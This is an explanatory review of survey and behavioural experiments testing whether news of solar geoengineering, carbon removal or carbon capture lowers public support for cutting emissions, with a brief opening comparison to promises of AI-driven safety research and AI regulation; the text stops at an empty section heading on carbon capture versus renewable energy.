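# Do promised technological fixes reduce public support for precaution? The experimental evidence and what it predicts for AI

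## What is the worry, and how do experiments test it?

Some scientists propose to cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Critics have feared for decades that reading about this idea makes people less willing to support a carbon tax, because they may see less reason to pay for cutting emissions now if they think engineers can deal with warming later.

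The same question now comes up about AI, because some developers hope to use AI systems to do much of the research that would make later systems safe. A voter who hears that promise might see less need to regulate AI development in the meantime.

Both cases contrast a precaution with a promised fix. A precaution is a costly action taken now to prevent or limit a harm. A promised fix is a technology that is not yet available at scale but that its backers say could solve or greatly reduce the problem later. For the climate, the main precaution is mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers call it crowding out when news of a fix lowers support for precaution, and crowding in when the news raises support.

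Most of the experiments concern three climate technologies. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the atmosphere. It would work fast, but the legal scholar Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, pointed out that it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and that temperatures would rise rapidly if the spraying stopped. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for instance by fertilising the ocean so that plankton absorb more of it, or by filtering the air in industrial plants. Carbon capture collects the gas at a power station or factory and stores it underground. Lin wrote that experts generally agree that geoengineering is no substitute for cutting emissions. A public that gave up on those cuts because of geoengineering would be relying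 on a partial remedy.

### From fire insurance to the upper atmosphere

This worry is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance. Insurers once used it for people of bad character whom they refused to cover, and for contracts that might tempt honest people to do wrong. It now means that being insured against a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it. For example, a homeowner with fire insurance takes fewer precautions against fire.

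Lin collected evidence that people do behave like this. Health insurance raises the demand for medical care. One study of compulsory car insurance found a two per cent rise in traffic deaths for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. But the effect occurs only if the insured person responds to incentives, controls the risk, and regards money as adequate compensation for the loss. Workplace injury rates do not reliably rise with more generous compensation, and researchers attribute this to the higher premiums that employers with bad safety records pay.

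Keith (2000) applied the idea to the climate in a review of the history and prospects of geoengineering. He asked whether merely knowing about a cheap, low-risk method would "weaken the political will to mitigate anthropogenic climate forcing". For example, governments might postpone emission cuts because biological carbon sinks were cheap, and then find that the sinks leaked. He also reported that policy analysts had argued over whether public reports should mention geoengineering, in case policymakers took it too seriously and deferred action. The worry was therefore influencing what experts published before anyone had measured the effect.

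By 2010 a committee of the British House of Commons had dismissed the fear as not evidence-based. It thought it equally plausible that research into geoengineering would convince people that warming was a serious threat. Lin disagreed, partly because of a precedent. Policymakers had once avoided discussing adaptation (sea walls, for example) for fear of weakening support for mitigation, but when the prospect of having to adapt became familiar, it prompted no rush to cut emissions. Lin saw no reason to expect the prospect of geoengineering to do more. But Lin also conceded that nobody can tell how much mitigation there would have been without the talk of adaptation, which weakens the precedent. Measuring such an effect requires a comparison group, and Lin thought it impractical to build one around real geoengineering projects. Experimenters have since built comparison groups around a few paragraphs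 of information instead.

Several researchers think "moral hazard" is the wrong name for this worry. Tsipiras and Grant (2022), in *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?*, find the term ambiguous in the geoengineering literature. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, call it a misnomer, or at least a misapplication of the strict economic definition. Moral hazard assumes two parties with partly opposed interests, an insurer and an insured. Lin cast the government that sponsors the technology as the insurer and the voters or policymakers who might ease off on mitigation as the insured, but he admitted that these roles overlap. There is also no contract, so someone who has read a news story about stratospheric particles has only the possibility of protection, not the cover that a homeowner's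 policy provides.

"Risk compensation" avoids this difficulty because it needs no second party. The term describes people who take more risks because they feel safer, such as drivers who put on a seat belt and then drive less carefully. The evidence for this effect is patchy. Lin cited a review that found it after some safety measures but not after others. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, list other competing terms, including "mitigation deterrence" and "crowding out". Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues propose "risk-response feedback" as a replacement in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*. "Crowding out" has the advantage of naming only the result, a fall in support, and not the cause, which researchers dispute.

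Whichever of these names we use, a fall in support might not be a mistake. Reynolds, in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation Concern*, argues from the basic economics of substitutes that doing less mitigation in response to climate engineering could bring net benefits. This is a fair point about a technology in use, but it is much less reassuring when the technology is only a promise.

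### Why support could fall or rise

Learning of a promised fix can lower people's support for precaution in two ways. They may feel less threatened, because if engineers can hold the temperature down, floods and heatwaves look less likely and a carbon tax looks less urgent. Or they may stay just as worried about the climate but vote against the tax because they think emission cuts are no longer necessary.

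Other reactions raise support for cutting emissions. A reader who learns that serious scientists are considering geoengineering at all may be alarmed and infer that the situation is worse than she had thought. Someone who dislikes the idea of particles in the stratosphere has a new reason to want emissions cut, because then nobody will need to spray. Cherry and colleagues describe a strategic version, in which a country or group that expects others to overuse the technology can limit the damage by cutting emissions more. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, even advise opponents of geoengineering to use the subject to draw attention to the underlying problem.

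Support can also rise out of plain resistance to the message, which psychologists call reactance. A reader who feels that a cheerful article is pushing her to stop worrying about emissions may dig in and back the cuts harder. (If an article pressed her to accept the cuts, the same reflex would work against them.)

These reactions can cancel out. Suppose a text lowers support by half a point on a five-point scale among a quarter of its readers, raises it by half a point among another quarter, and doesn't affect the rest. Average support stays the same, although the text affected half the readers. Many experimenters therefore also ask about perceived threat and other intermediate attitudes, and compare people with different politics or levels of prior concern.

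### How a typical experiment works

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) report an experiment with the usual design. They recruited US residents online and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior concern, so a later difference too large for chance must come from what the groups read.

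Everybody read three short texts. Two of them, on abortion and on the gene-editing method CRISPR, were the same for all. The remaining text differed:

- The treatment group (910 people) read a paragraph on climate change, then a paragraph on solar geoengineering with its risks and benefits.
- The salience control (678 people) read the same material on climate change, then a paragraph on ordinary mitigation.
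- The plain control (696 people) read about racism and saw nothing on the climate.

The unrelated texts hid the purpose of the study. People who guess what a researcher is after may supply it.

Two control groups are useful because reading about the climate might itself change people's support for a carbon tax. Suppose that any text about the climate raises support by 0.1 points because it brings the subject to mind, and that news of a fix lowers support by 0.1 points. The treatment group would then show the same support as the plain control group. Only a comparison with people who had read about the climate but not about the fix would show the fall.

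The choice of control group can change a result. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo asked people how likely they were to reduce their own emissions over the next year, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.25 in the treatment group, 3.29 in the plain control and 3.45 in the salience control. The treatment group's average was therefore almost the same as the plain control's but a statistically significant 0.20 points below the salience control's. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this as moral hazard because the treatment group was not reliably below the plain control, which is a reasonable reading but not the only one.

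Their salience text also contained a paragraph on mitigation, which may have raised people's intentions by itself, and they acknowledge that the two texts made readers think of different solutions. A cleaner control would have described only the problem. Outside the laboratory, the right comparison depends on what news of a fix displaces. If a story about stratospheric particles replaces one about wind power, 0.20 is the relevant number.

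After participants read the texts, researchers measure their stated preferences or their behaviour. Stated preferences are answers to questions, such as how far someone supports a carbon tax on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". They are easy to collect and bear directly on the political question, but some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, and some give the answer that sounds respectable. Behavioural measures record what people do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo let participants earn up to 30 pence in a quiz on the texts and give it to a climate charity, and counted clicks on a link to a real climate petition. Merk and Wagner worked outside a survey, counting "likes" and newsletter signups for an environmental organisation on Facebook across roughly 340,000 observations.

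Behaviour is not necessarily better evidence than stated opinion. Merk and Wagner concede that a "like" is a small act, and a gift of 30 pence is small too. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's data, support for the carbon tax correlated only modestly with donating to the climate charity (0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with clicking on the petition (0.15). A text could therefore change people's views on a tax without changing their donations, or the reverse.

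Researchers usually report effect sizes in standard deviations. Support for the carbon tax averaged 3.71 in the treatment group and 3.81 in the salience control, a gap of 0.10 points. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, was about 1.35. Dividing 0.10 by 1.35 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the middle person in the treatment group would be at about the 47th percentile of the control group instead of the 50th. Using standard deviations lets readers compare this study with others that used a seven-point scale or an index of several policies.

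The gap is small, and with groups of this size chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in seven. Failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, so some researchers add an equivalence test to check whether the effect is smaller than a stated size.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also report a "standardised coefficient" of −0.030 for the carbon tax, from a comparison of the treatment group with the plain control. This coefficient rescales the treatment variable as well as the answers, so it isn't directly comparable with effects that other studies report in standard deviations of the answers. In those units, the estimate is about −0.06 (−0.084 in raw points), which is about twice as large.

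### Three claims that are often run together

The claim that promised fixes weaken precaution can mean three things. The first is that individuals who hear of a fix become less willing to support or pay for emission cuts. The second is that people expect this reaction in others. For example, an official might block geoengineering research because she is sure that voters would support cuts less, even if no voter would. The third is that governments or firms use the promise to delay, whatever the public thinks.

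Clive Hamilton, a critic of geoengineering, made the claim about delay in the EuTRACE Journal (2013), writing that politicians will be tempted to seize on any apparently plausible method that excuses them from acting. His example was carbon capture, which Australia and the United States began promoting after announcing that they would not ratify the 1997 Kyoto agreement on emissions. The promise therefore helped both governments justify a decision they had already made. This is weak evidence that carbon capture changed anyone's mind, though Hamilton's claim doesn't depend on that.

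Survey experiments directly test only the claim that individuals relax when promised a technological fix. Cherry and colleagues object that such studies question people in isolation, whereas climate policy depends on how countries and groups react to one another. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo address a related doubt, that decision-makers matter more than the public. They reply that decision-makers in many political systems respond to public preferences to some degree. If public support holds, the public may keep decision-makers to their commitments. But a minister can still postpone a carbon tax by pointing to a future technology, even when public support for the tax hasn't changed.

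## Does hearing about solar geoengineering lower support for cutting emissions?

Hearing about solar geoengineering probably doesn't lower support for cutting emissions by much on average. Researchers in Britain and the United States have given several thousand people short, neutral accounts of solar geoengineering, and these people then supported emission cuts about as much as those who hadn't read the accounts. The larger experiments rule out a big fall in support, but at least one is compatible with a small fall, which could matter for a carbon tax that only a narrow majority supports.

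These findings hold for texts that describe the technology's risks as well as its benefits. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that a more enthusiastic description can have a different effect. The findings also come from two rich countries, and people who expect to suffer more from warming, or from a change in the monsoon, might react differently.

### Early tests in Britain and the United States

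*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother 2016) surveyed a nationally representative sample in Britain, giving some respondents a brief introduction to solar geoengineering before asking about their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy and their trust in climate science. For most people the introduction changed neither answer, and Fairbrother concluded that hearing about the technology was unlikely to erode support for emission cuts.

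The one exception was that hearing about geoengineering raised trust in climate science among political conservatives who answered the tax question first. Among most other voters, trust fell slightly, if at all. Fairbrother links the rise to a theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike the regulation it seems to call for. On that theory, a question about energy taxes reminds conservatives that the science might lead to higher taxes, and hearing about a technological alternative makes the science less threatening. Fairbrother claims only partial support for the theory, which seems right, since the result depends on one political group and one order of questions. The result also concerns trust, and conservatives can come to trust climate scientists more without wanting to pay the tax.

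An earlier experiment had pointed in a similar direction. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values shape their reading of scientific evidence, had about 1,500 people in each of the United States and Britain assess a scientific study on climate change. It found no support for the moral hazard hypothesis, and it reported that information about geoengineering could reduce disagreement between people with different cultural outlooks. But how people judge a study is only indirect evidence of whether they would support a tax. Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* also objected that the text used in the experiment presented misinformation as fact and hardly depicted geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits. If that is correct, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of balanced information.

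*In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight experiments, with 2,514 participants in total, that tested whether information about technologies including solar geoengineering and carbon removal weakens commitment to mitigation. The information was of the kind people might come across in the news. Austin and Converse found no "compelling evidence of strong or reliable effects".

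That wording needs to be careful because each experiment was too small to detect a small effect reliably. The eight experiments had 2,514 participants in total, or about 314 each. If one such experiment split its participants into two equal groups, and reading about the technology truly lowered commitment by 0.1 standard deviations, it would detect the fall only about 14 per cent of the time. Chance differences between groups of 157 people are typically as large as that effect. Eight failures to find a clear fall are more informative than one, and pooling all the participants would make the typical chance difference about a third as large. But pooling works well only if the experiments tested much the same thing.

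*Geoengineering and Licensing* (Austin, 2020), a master's thesis that Converse supervised, describes seven experiments with 1,985 participants and gives a better idea of the approach. Austin varied the circumstances to look for any in which geoengineering might do harm, and measured how urgent people felt mitigation was and how motivated they were to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Neither fell immediately after people read neutral descriptions of the technologies. The thesis and the article probably share many of their experiments, so they shouldn't be counted as fifteen separate failures to find the effect. The finding is also limited to immediate effects, and a person unaffected by reading about geoengineering once might still become less concerned about mitigation after ten years of reading about it.

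### An experiment that hid its purpose

People with strong opinions on the climate are more likely to sign up for a study advertised as being about climate change, and they may then guess what the researchers hope to find. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tried to prevent both problems in the American experiment described above.

The researchers advertised a study of current topics and didn't mention the climate. Along with the unrelated texts, they included many unrelated questions. Participants were asked for their views on a carbon tax, but also on food and drug regulation and the rules of the US Senate. They also said how likely they were in the next year to reduce their emissions, join a protest march, leave their jobs or stop eating meat.

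Participants could also keep their quiz earnings of up to 30 pence or give them to one of three funds, for global poverty, climate change or the long-term future of humanity. The climate petition appeared beside petitions on abortion access and Senate reform. The researchers did not track signatures, which protected participants' anonymity. In the results below, the salience control group had read about ordinary mitigation, and the plain control group had read nothing about the climate.

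| Outcome | Plain control | Salience control | Read about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate fund | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average gift to it, counting non-givers as zero | 3.16p | 3.32p | 3.40p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |

People who had read about geoengineering gave to the climate fund slightly more often than the others and clicked on the petition slightly less often, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, the share of donors was 0.6 percentage points higher than in the plain control, plus or minus about 3.3 points, so the true effect could be a fall of up to 2.7 points. Because only about 15 per cent of people gave to the fund at all, a fall that large would mean losing nearly a fifth of the donors. The donation measure would also miss any loss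 of interest in the climate among participants who would have given to the poverty fund anyway.

Opinions are harder to reward because there is no correct answer. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which participants give their own answers and estimate what percentage of the others will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Since people tend to underestimate how many others share their views, an honest answer has the best chance of scoring well. The top third of scorers earned a bonus of 15 pence, a modest incentive to be honest.

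### How large a fall could the experiment have missed?

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found no significant effect, and they use equivalence tests to make the stronger claim that they have evidence there is no effect of any meaningful size.

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the treatment has no effect. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large effect, especially if the sample is small.

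An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter. The researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They then test separately whether the treatment lowers support by at least that much and whether it raises support by at least that much. If the data contradict both possibilities, they conclude that the effect is smaller than 0.2 points in either direction.

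The carbon tax shows how much depends on the size they choose. Compared with the plain control, reading about geoengineering lowered support for the tax by an estimated 0.084 points on the five-point scale. The standard error was 0.049, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate:

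−0.084 ± (1.96 × 0.049) = −0.084 ± 0.096

The interval therefore runs from about −0.18 to +0.01. It includes zero, so the researchers cannot claim to have found a fall in support. It also includes a fall of 0.18 points, equivalent to 18 people in every hundred moving one step down the scale, for instance from "strongly support" to the next answer. The estimate itself is equivalent to about 8 in every hundred doing so.

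Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran equivalence tests for three effect sizes, equal to about 0.03, 0.14 and 0.21 points on the tax question. They could rule out a fall of 0.21 points but not a fall of 0.14. They conclude that the effect is "either null or rather small" and unlikely to be relevant to public policy. The claim that the effect is null or small is well supported, but the claim about policy is harder to accept, because a shift of 0.14 points could easily decide a close referendum.

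The p-value is another reason not to treat the carbon-tax result as clear evidence of no effect. It was 0.083 in a two-sided test, which counts chance rises in support as well as chance falls. The moral hazard hypothesis predicts only a fall, and a one-sided test would give about 0.04, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. However, the researchers had committed in advance to testing for changes in both directions. They had also set a stricter threshold of 0.01, which the one-sided result would not meet, because they were testing five outcomes and any one of them might look significant by chance.

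The other reason is the choice of control group. Support for the tax was slightly higher in the salience control than in the plain control, so the geoengineering group trailed the salience control by more, an adjusted 0.106 points. The group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.05 and an interval from roughly −0.20 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. This result would also fail the stricter threshold. But intention to reduce emissions was lower in the same comparison too, and together the two results suggest that reading about geoengineering left people slightly less supportive of mitigation than reading about mitigation did.

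A supplementary Bayesian analysis supports the researchers' view. For the carbon tax, the data raised the odds that the groups do not differ by a factor of 9 to 14, depending on the starting assumptions. For donations and petition clicks, the factor was between 22 and 38. This is substantial evidence against a sizeable effect. It is less informative about a tiny effect, because the analysis compares zero with a wide range of possible effects, and data from a tiny effect would fit zero better than they would fit most of that range.

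Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also argue that better experiments are less likely to find moral hazard. They scored five earlier studies on whether they hid their purpose, had a salience control and measured behaviour. Two studies, including Fairbrother's, had two of these features, and both found that people did not reduce their support. The other three had fewer, but only one of them found a fall in support, while two found a rise. If weak designs produce spurious results, they seem to do so in both directions, and five studies are too few to establish a pattern.

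Hiding the study's purpose also had drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that a single paragraph on geoengineering, placed among other topics, may have been too weak to affect anyone, and that the many questions may have tired participants. But only about 4 per cent failed the comprehension questions, so most had at least understood what they read.

### Adding a message about cutting emissions

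Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, separated the two things that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's salience text had combined, the climate problem and ordinary mitigation. They surveyed 2,509 US residents in April 2024, with quotas for gender and party. Everyone first read an explanation of how carbon emissions warm the planet, including the fact that past emissions will go on warming it for hundreds or even thousands of years. The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups:

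- The control group read nothing more.
- The decarbonisation group read that reducing emissions is essential, with a list of key steps and a picture of solar panels and wind turbines.
- The geoengineering group read that emission cuts will not immediately repair the atmosphere and that scientists are researching other ways to cool the planet. The text then described spraying particles into the stratosphere, with some of the risks and benefits.
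- The last group read the decarbonisation message followed by the geoengineering message.

The control group served as a salience control and read about no solution. The geoengineering text did not describe the technology as either a substitute for emission cuts or a complement to them, so readers had to decide that for themselves.

Participants did learn from the text. The researchers asked which of four technologies, two of which were made up, some experts regarded as promising. About 70 per cent of those who had read the geoengineering text chose the release of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, against about 20 per cent of those who hadn't. So the lack of an effect on policy support can't be explained by readers skipping the text or already knowing its contents.

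At the end of the survey, people rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards, subsidies for renewable energy and more nuclear power. The researchers averaged the ratings into one index. None of the messages changed the index significantly, and all the estimates were slightly above zero. The group that read both messages scored 0.053 standard deviations higher than the control group (p = 0.099), which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.12.

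The estimate for people who read only about geoengineering was also positive and should be about as precise, so a fall in support of more than about 0.06 standard deviations would be hard to reconcile with the data. In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment, the interval for the carbon tax extends down to −0.13 standard deviations. Antoan and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence against crowding out, at least for climate policy in general.

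An average across eight policies can hide a fall in support for one of them, though. Reading about an engineering solution might raise support for nuclear power but lower it for a tax. The researchers also looked at each policy separately and reported only increases. The decarbonisation message raised support for nuclear power, and the geoengineering message may have done so as well. All the messages may have raised support for encouraging people to use less energy. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and present them as something for later studies to test.

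### Readers became less hopeful about technology

Reading about geoengineering hardly changed policy support, but it did change some of the attitudes behind it. Before the policy questions, Antoan and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that technology would probably solve global warming within 50 years without significant emission cuts. Reading about geoengineering lowered agreement by 0.144 standard deviations, the opposite of what we would expect if promised fixes made people complacent. It also raised, by 0.195 standard deviations, agreement that without emission cuts now, the world would probably have to use "unproven technologies with harmful consequences". Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

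Reading about geoengineering surprisingly weakened belief in a technological fix, plausibly because many people had a vague hope that engineers would find a solution. The text gave them a specific proposal, spraying sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, and described its drawbacks. The decarbonisation message, a direct appeal to cut emissions, also reduced this belief, but by less (p = 0.036) than the balanced account of geoengineering.

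Worry about global warming also rose, by a much smaller 0.036 standard deviations (p = 0.066). Among the separate groups, only people who read about geoengineering alone were significantly more worried than the control group. The difference between the two geoengineering groups could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so this doesn't establish that adding the decarbonisation message reduced worry.

One result gives some reason for caution about presenting geoengineering by itself. People who read both messages became more convinced that cutting emissions now could limit future warming, by 0.079 standard deviations. Among people who read only about geoengineering, the estimated change was in the opposite direction, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.012). They had read that emission cuts would not immediately repair the atmosphere, so perhaps some concluded that cuts would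 achieve little. This would differ from the crowding out that critics usually describe, because these readers would be no less afraid of climate change but would have less faith in cutting emissions.

Policy support did not change along with these attitudes. Most people had probably never considered whether they might one day need protection from a failed climate technology, so a few sentences could shift their answers. Their views on fuel standards and carbon taxes were older and more closely tied to their politics. The changes in attitude may also have partly cancelled out, with more fear of the alternatives raising support and less faith in emission cuts lowering it.

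### Differences between groups of readers

Antoan and colleagues also checked whether opposite reactions in different groups were cancelling out. They asked participants about their politics and climate beliefs before showing the messages, so the messages could not have affected how participants were grouped.

The geoengineering text raised support for emission policies by about 0.12 standard deviations among people who had said they were slightly or not at all concerned about global warming. The difference from the effect on more concerned people was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The estimated effect was also more positive for non-liberals than for liberals (p = 0.059 for the difference), and for people who attributed less of the warming to human activity than for those who attributed more (p = 0.055). The estimate for liberals was slightly negative but compatible with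 no effect.

The three results that narrowly miss the threshold in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. Americans who are unconcerned about the climate also tend to be conservative and to doubt that humans are responsible, so the three comparisons largely pick out the same people. The pattern also conflicts with an earlier American experiment, in which Cherry and colleagues (2021) found that support for a carbon tax rose among people with egalitarian and communitarian outlooks, many of whom are probably liberals.

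Antoan and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect could explain the pattern: a survey cannot record an increase in support among people who already give the highest possible answer. Someone who strongly supports all eight policies scores 5 out of 5 before and after reading, even if the text has made her more determined, whereas a sceptic's score of 2 can still increase. The same problem may affect Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment, where 57 per cent of participants were liberals and average support for the carbon tax was already about 3.8 out of 5.

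Crowding out would show among committed supporters even if a ceiling hid crowding in, because someone at 5 can still move down the scale. The lack of any clear fall among liberals is therefore fairly good evidence that news of geoengineering doesn't make the public's strongest supporters of emission cuts relax. The evidence is weaker for people who already oppose the cuts, because they are near the bottom of the scale and have little room to fall. If the text merely made people less sure of their answers, sceptics would tend to move up towards the middle and supporters down towards it. That would produce much the same pattern even if no sceptic had been persuaded to support the cuts.

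## Does hearing about carbon removal or carbon capture lower it?

The few experiments on carbon removal suggest that hearing about it lowers support for cutting emissions slightly or not at all. An American study in 2017 found that some texts about carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which might reduce support for climate policies because people who feel less threatened tend to support them less. A 2022 study by the same researchers found mostly no effect. The evidence on carbon capture is less settled, because in one experiment American conservatives supported renewable energy less when they saw a capture policy beside it.

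### Why carbon removal might reassure people more

Solar geoengineering leaves carbon dioxide in the air, and reading about it made Americans more worried about having to rely on unproven technologies. That worry may help sustain support for emission cuts. Carbon removal gives readers less reason to worry, because it takes the gas that causes warming out of the air without spraying anything into the stratosphere. If engineers could do it cheaply and on a huge scale, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today and removed in 2050 would do much less harm than a tonne left in the air.

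Kim Wolske, who worked on the 2017 study, told EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, that people who hear about carbon removal may think we can go on burning fossil fuels and remove the carbon later. She added that the technologies may never be built, and that they might not survive in the market without a price on carbon. If she is right about the market, crowding out would be especially damaging here. Voters who turned against a carbon price because they expected carbon removal to work would also be taking away the money that could pay for it.

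Some removal methods, especially tree planting, also sound gentle. In *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies*, Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026) linked public support in the United States for six removal methods and four low-carbon energy technologies to how natural each one seemed to people.

But many people don't think removal would solve climate change. *Public perceptions of carbon dioxide removal*, a study of Americans and Britons, found that people thought it too slow for the climate crisis and didn't think it addressed the root causes, presumably because it doesn't change how we produce and use energy. *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews* reports that people associate machines that filter carbon dioxide out of the air with words such as "artificial" and "risky", and that Swiss respondents rated the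 machines' risks highest and their benefits lowest among five removal methods. Someone may well prefer these machines to putting particles in the stratosphere and still not trust them enough to give up on a carbon tax.

### A smaller sense of threat

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) set out to learn which reaction wins. They surveyed 984 US adults online and compared a control group with people who had read about one of the following:

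- carbon removal in general, with no particular method mentioned
- bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants, burning them for energy, and burying the carbon dioxide that would otherwise go up the chimney
- direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air
- reforestation

The researchers then measured how threatening people found climate change and how much they supported policies to cut emissions. The texts on carbon removal in general, bioenergy and direct air capture all reduced the perceived threat, and the researchers estimated that this reduction lowered support for the policies. The reforestation text did not lower support by reducing perceived threat, and among conservatives it directly raised support for cutting emissions.

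The reforestation result is a useful clue, but EPIC's account of the study suggests two possible explanations for it. One is that planting trees would remove little carbon, so readers may not have thought it reduced the danger much. The other is that people may see reforestation as more natural. The first fits moral hazard better, since a fix has to look big enough to solve the problem before people can relax. Naturalness might explain why people like tree planting, but it's less clear why liking it would make a conservative more willing to support limits on emissions.

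The estimated loss of support due to lower perceived threat was larger among conservatives than among liberals, because conservatives' support for climate policy depended more closely on how threatened they felt. Many liberals may support a carbon tax whether they are very worried or only fairly worried. The difference isn't evidence that the texts reassured conservatives more, since the paper's main statistical model assumed the same fall in perceived threat whatever a person's politics.

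Among conservatives, some of the texts also had an estimated positive effect through other routes, which offset part of the loss. EPIC left this out of its announcement, which presented the study as finding that knowing about carbon removal poses a risk to efforts to cut emissions, and said that reading about the technologies "eroded support for climate mitigation policies". The study's main finding is narrower because it concerns an indirect effect.

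### What an indirect effect can and cannot show

An indirect effect is the part of a text's effect on support that comes from changing another attitude, here the sense of threat. Researchers estimate it by multiplying two numbers: how much the text changes the sense of threat, and how much support differs between people who read the same text but feel more or less threatened.

Suppose that a text on direct air capture lowers the sense of threat by 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose also that, among people who read the same text, those who feel one standard deviation more threatened are 0.5 standard deviations more supportive of climate policy. (These numbers are invented.) The indirect effect is then:

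−0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10 standard deviations

The text may also affect support in ways that have nothing to do with threat. For example, a conservative who has disliked climate policy because it seemed to mean only taxes and restrictions might warm to it after reading about a new industry. Researchers call whatever doesn't run through the measured attitude the direct effect. If it were +0.08, the total effect would be:

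−0.10 + 0.08 = −0.02 standard deviations

Support would hardly have changed, and yet the researchers could correctly report an indirect fall.

A study can also report an indirect effect without a clear total effect when nothing offsets the indirect effect, because indirect effects are often easier to detect. If Campbell-Arvai and colleagues' participants were split evenly among the five groups, each group had just under 200 people. Average support in two groups of that size typically differs by about 0.10 standard deviations by chance alone, so a true total fall of 0.10 would usually not be statistically significant. The indirect estimate excludes chance differences in support that are unrelated to threat. With the invented numbers above, its standard error would be about 0.05, so the same fall of 0.10 would be on the edge of statistical significance.

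This extra sensitivity depends on the assumption that feeling less threatened lowers support. The researchers could randomly assign the texts but not how threatened people felt. People who feel very threatened by climate change differ from others in their politics, what they read and whom they trust, and any of these may be the real reason they support climate policy. People who already favour a carbon tax may also describe climate change as threatening because that justifies the tax. In either case, the 0.5 in the example would be too high, and the true indirect effect would be closer to zero than −0.10, or even zero.

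The total effect matters most for predicting a vote on a carbon tax. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues put the simple comparison of support between the groups in an online supplement. In their abstract, they claim that learning about certain methods "indirectly reduces support", not that total support fell after people read any of the texts. The study is good evidence that some descriptions of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening to readers, but much weaker evidence that they made readers less willing to cut emissions.

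### The same researchers try again

Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues returned to the question in 2022 with two new experiments, reported in *Moral hazard or not?*. They wanted to explain why some studies found that support fell, others that it rose, and others that it didn't change. They suspected that the result depended on whether the text participants read described the effects of climate change, such as heatwaves and floods, as well as the technology.

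The Ford School of Public Policy's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) describes the designs. The first experiment was part of an existing national survey on energy and the environment and tested a message about carbon removal alone. The second had four groups and tested information about removal and information about climate change, separately and together. Comparing the people who read about both with those who read only about climate change helps separate the effect of learning about removal from the effect of being reminded of climate change.

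Hart and colleagues report that the results "predominantly align with a null effect". The first experiment showed signs of a very small fall in support, but whether the fall appeared depended on whether they adjusted for political ideology. Random assignment should already make the groups politically similar, so adjusting for ideology should make the estimate more precise without changing it much. A finding that depends on this adjustment was probably close to the threshold of significance, so it is weak evidence that support fell. Neither experiment found that news of removal raised support.

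The follow-up also casts doubt on the mechanism from 2017, that hearing about removal lowers support by making climate change seem less threatening. According to the Ford School, information about removal had minimal effects on how risky people thought climate change was, even when the text spelled out the risks.

Dörpmund and colleagues (2025) misreport this result. They list Hart and colleagues' 2022 paper among studies finding that knowledge of carbon removal may heighten the perception of risk and strengthen concern about the climate. Hart and colleagues found a greater sense of threat, which indirectly raised policy support, but they attribute both effects to information about the effects of climate change. They report no evidence that information about removal had such an effect. The mistake is understandable because the same experiment tested both kinds of information.

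Sol Hart concluded that any moral hazard is likely to be very small, and that communicators needn't worry much about discussing "things like carbon capture". The first conclusion seems right for carbon removal. It agrees with Austin and Converse's experiments, which had mostly null results and some of which covered removal, and with the behaviour Merk and Wagner recorded on Facebook. Their messages about removal made people neither more nor less willing to engage with an environmental organisation than ordinary climate messages did, except when the messengers and descriptions were extreme. But Hart and colleagues tested proposals to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Capturing it at a power station is a different proposal with different politics, so Hart's reassurance may not apply to it.

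### Carbon capture against renewable energy

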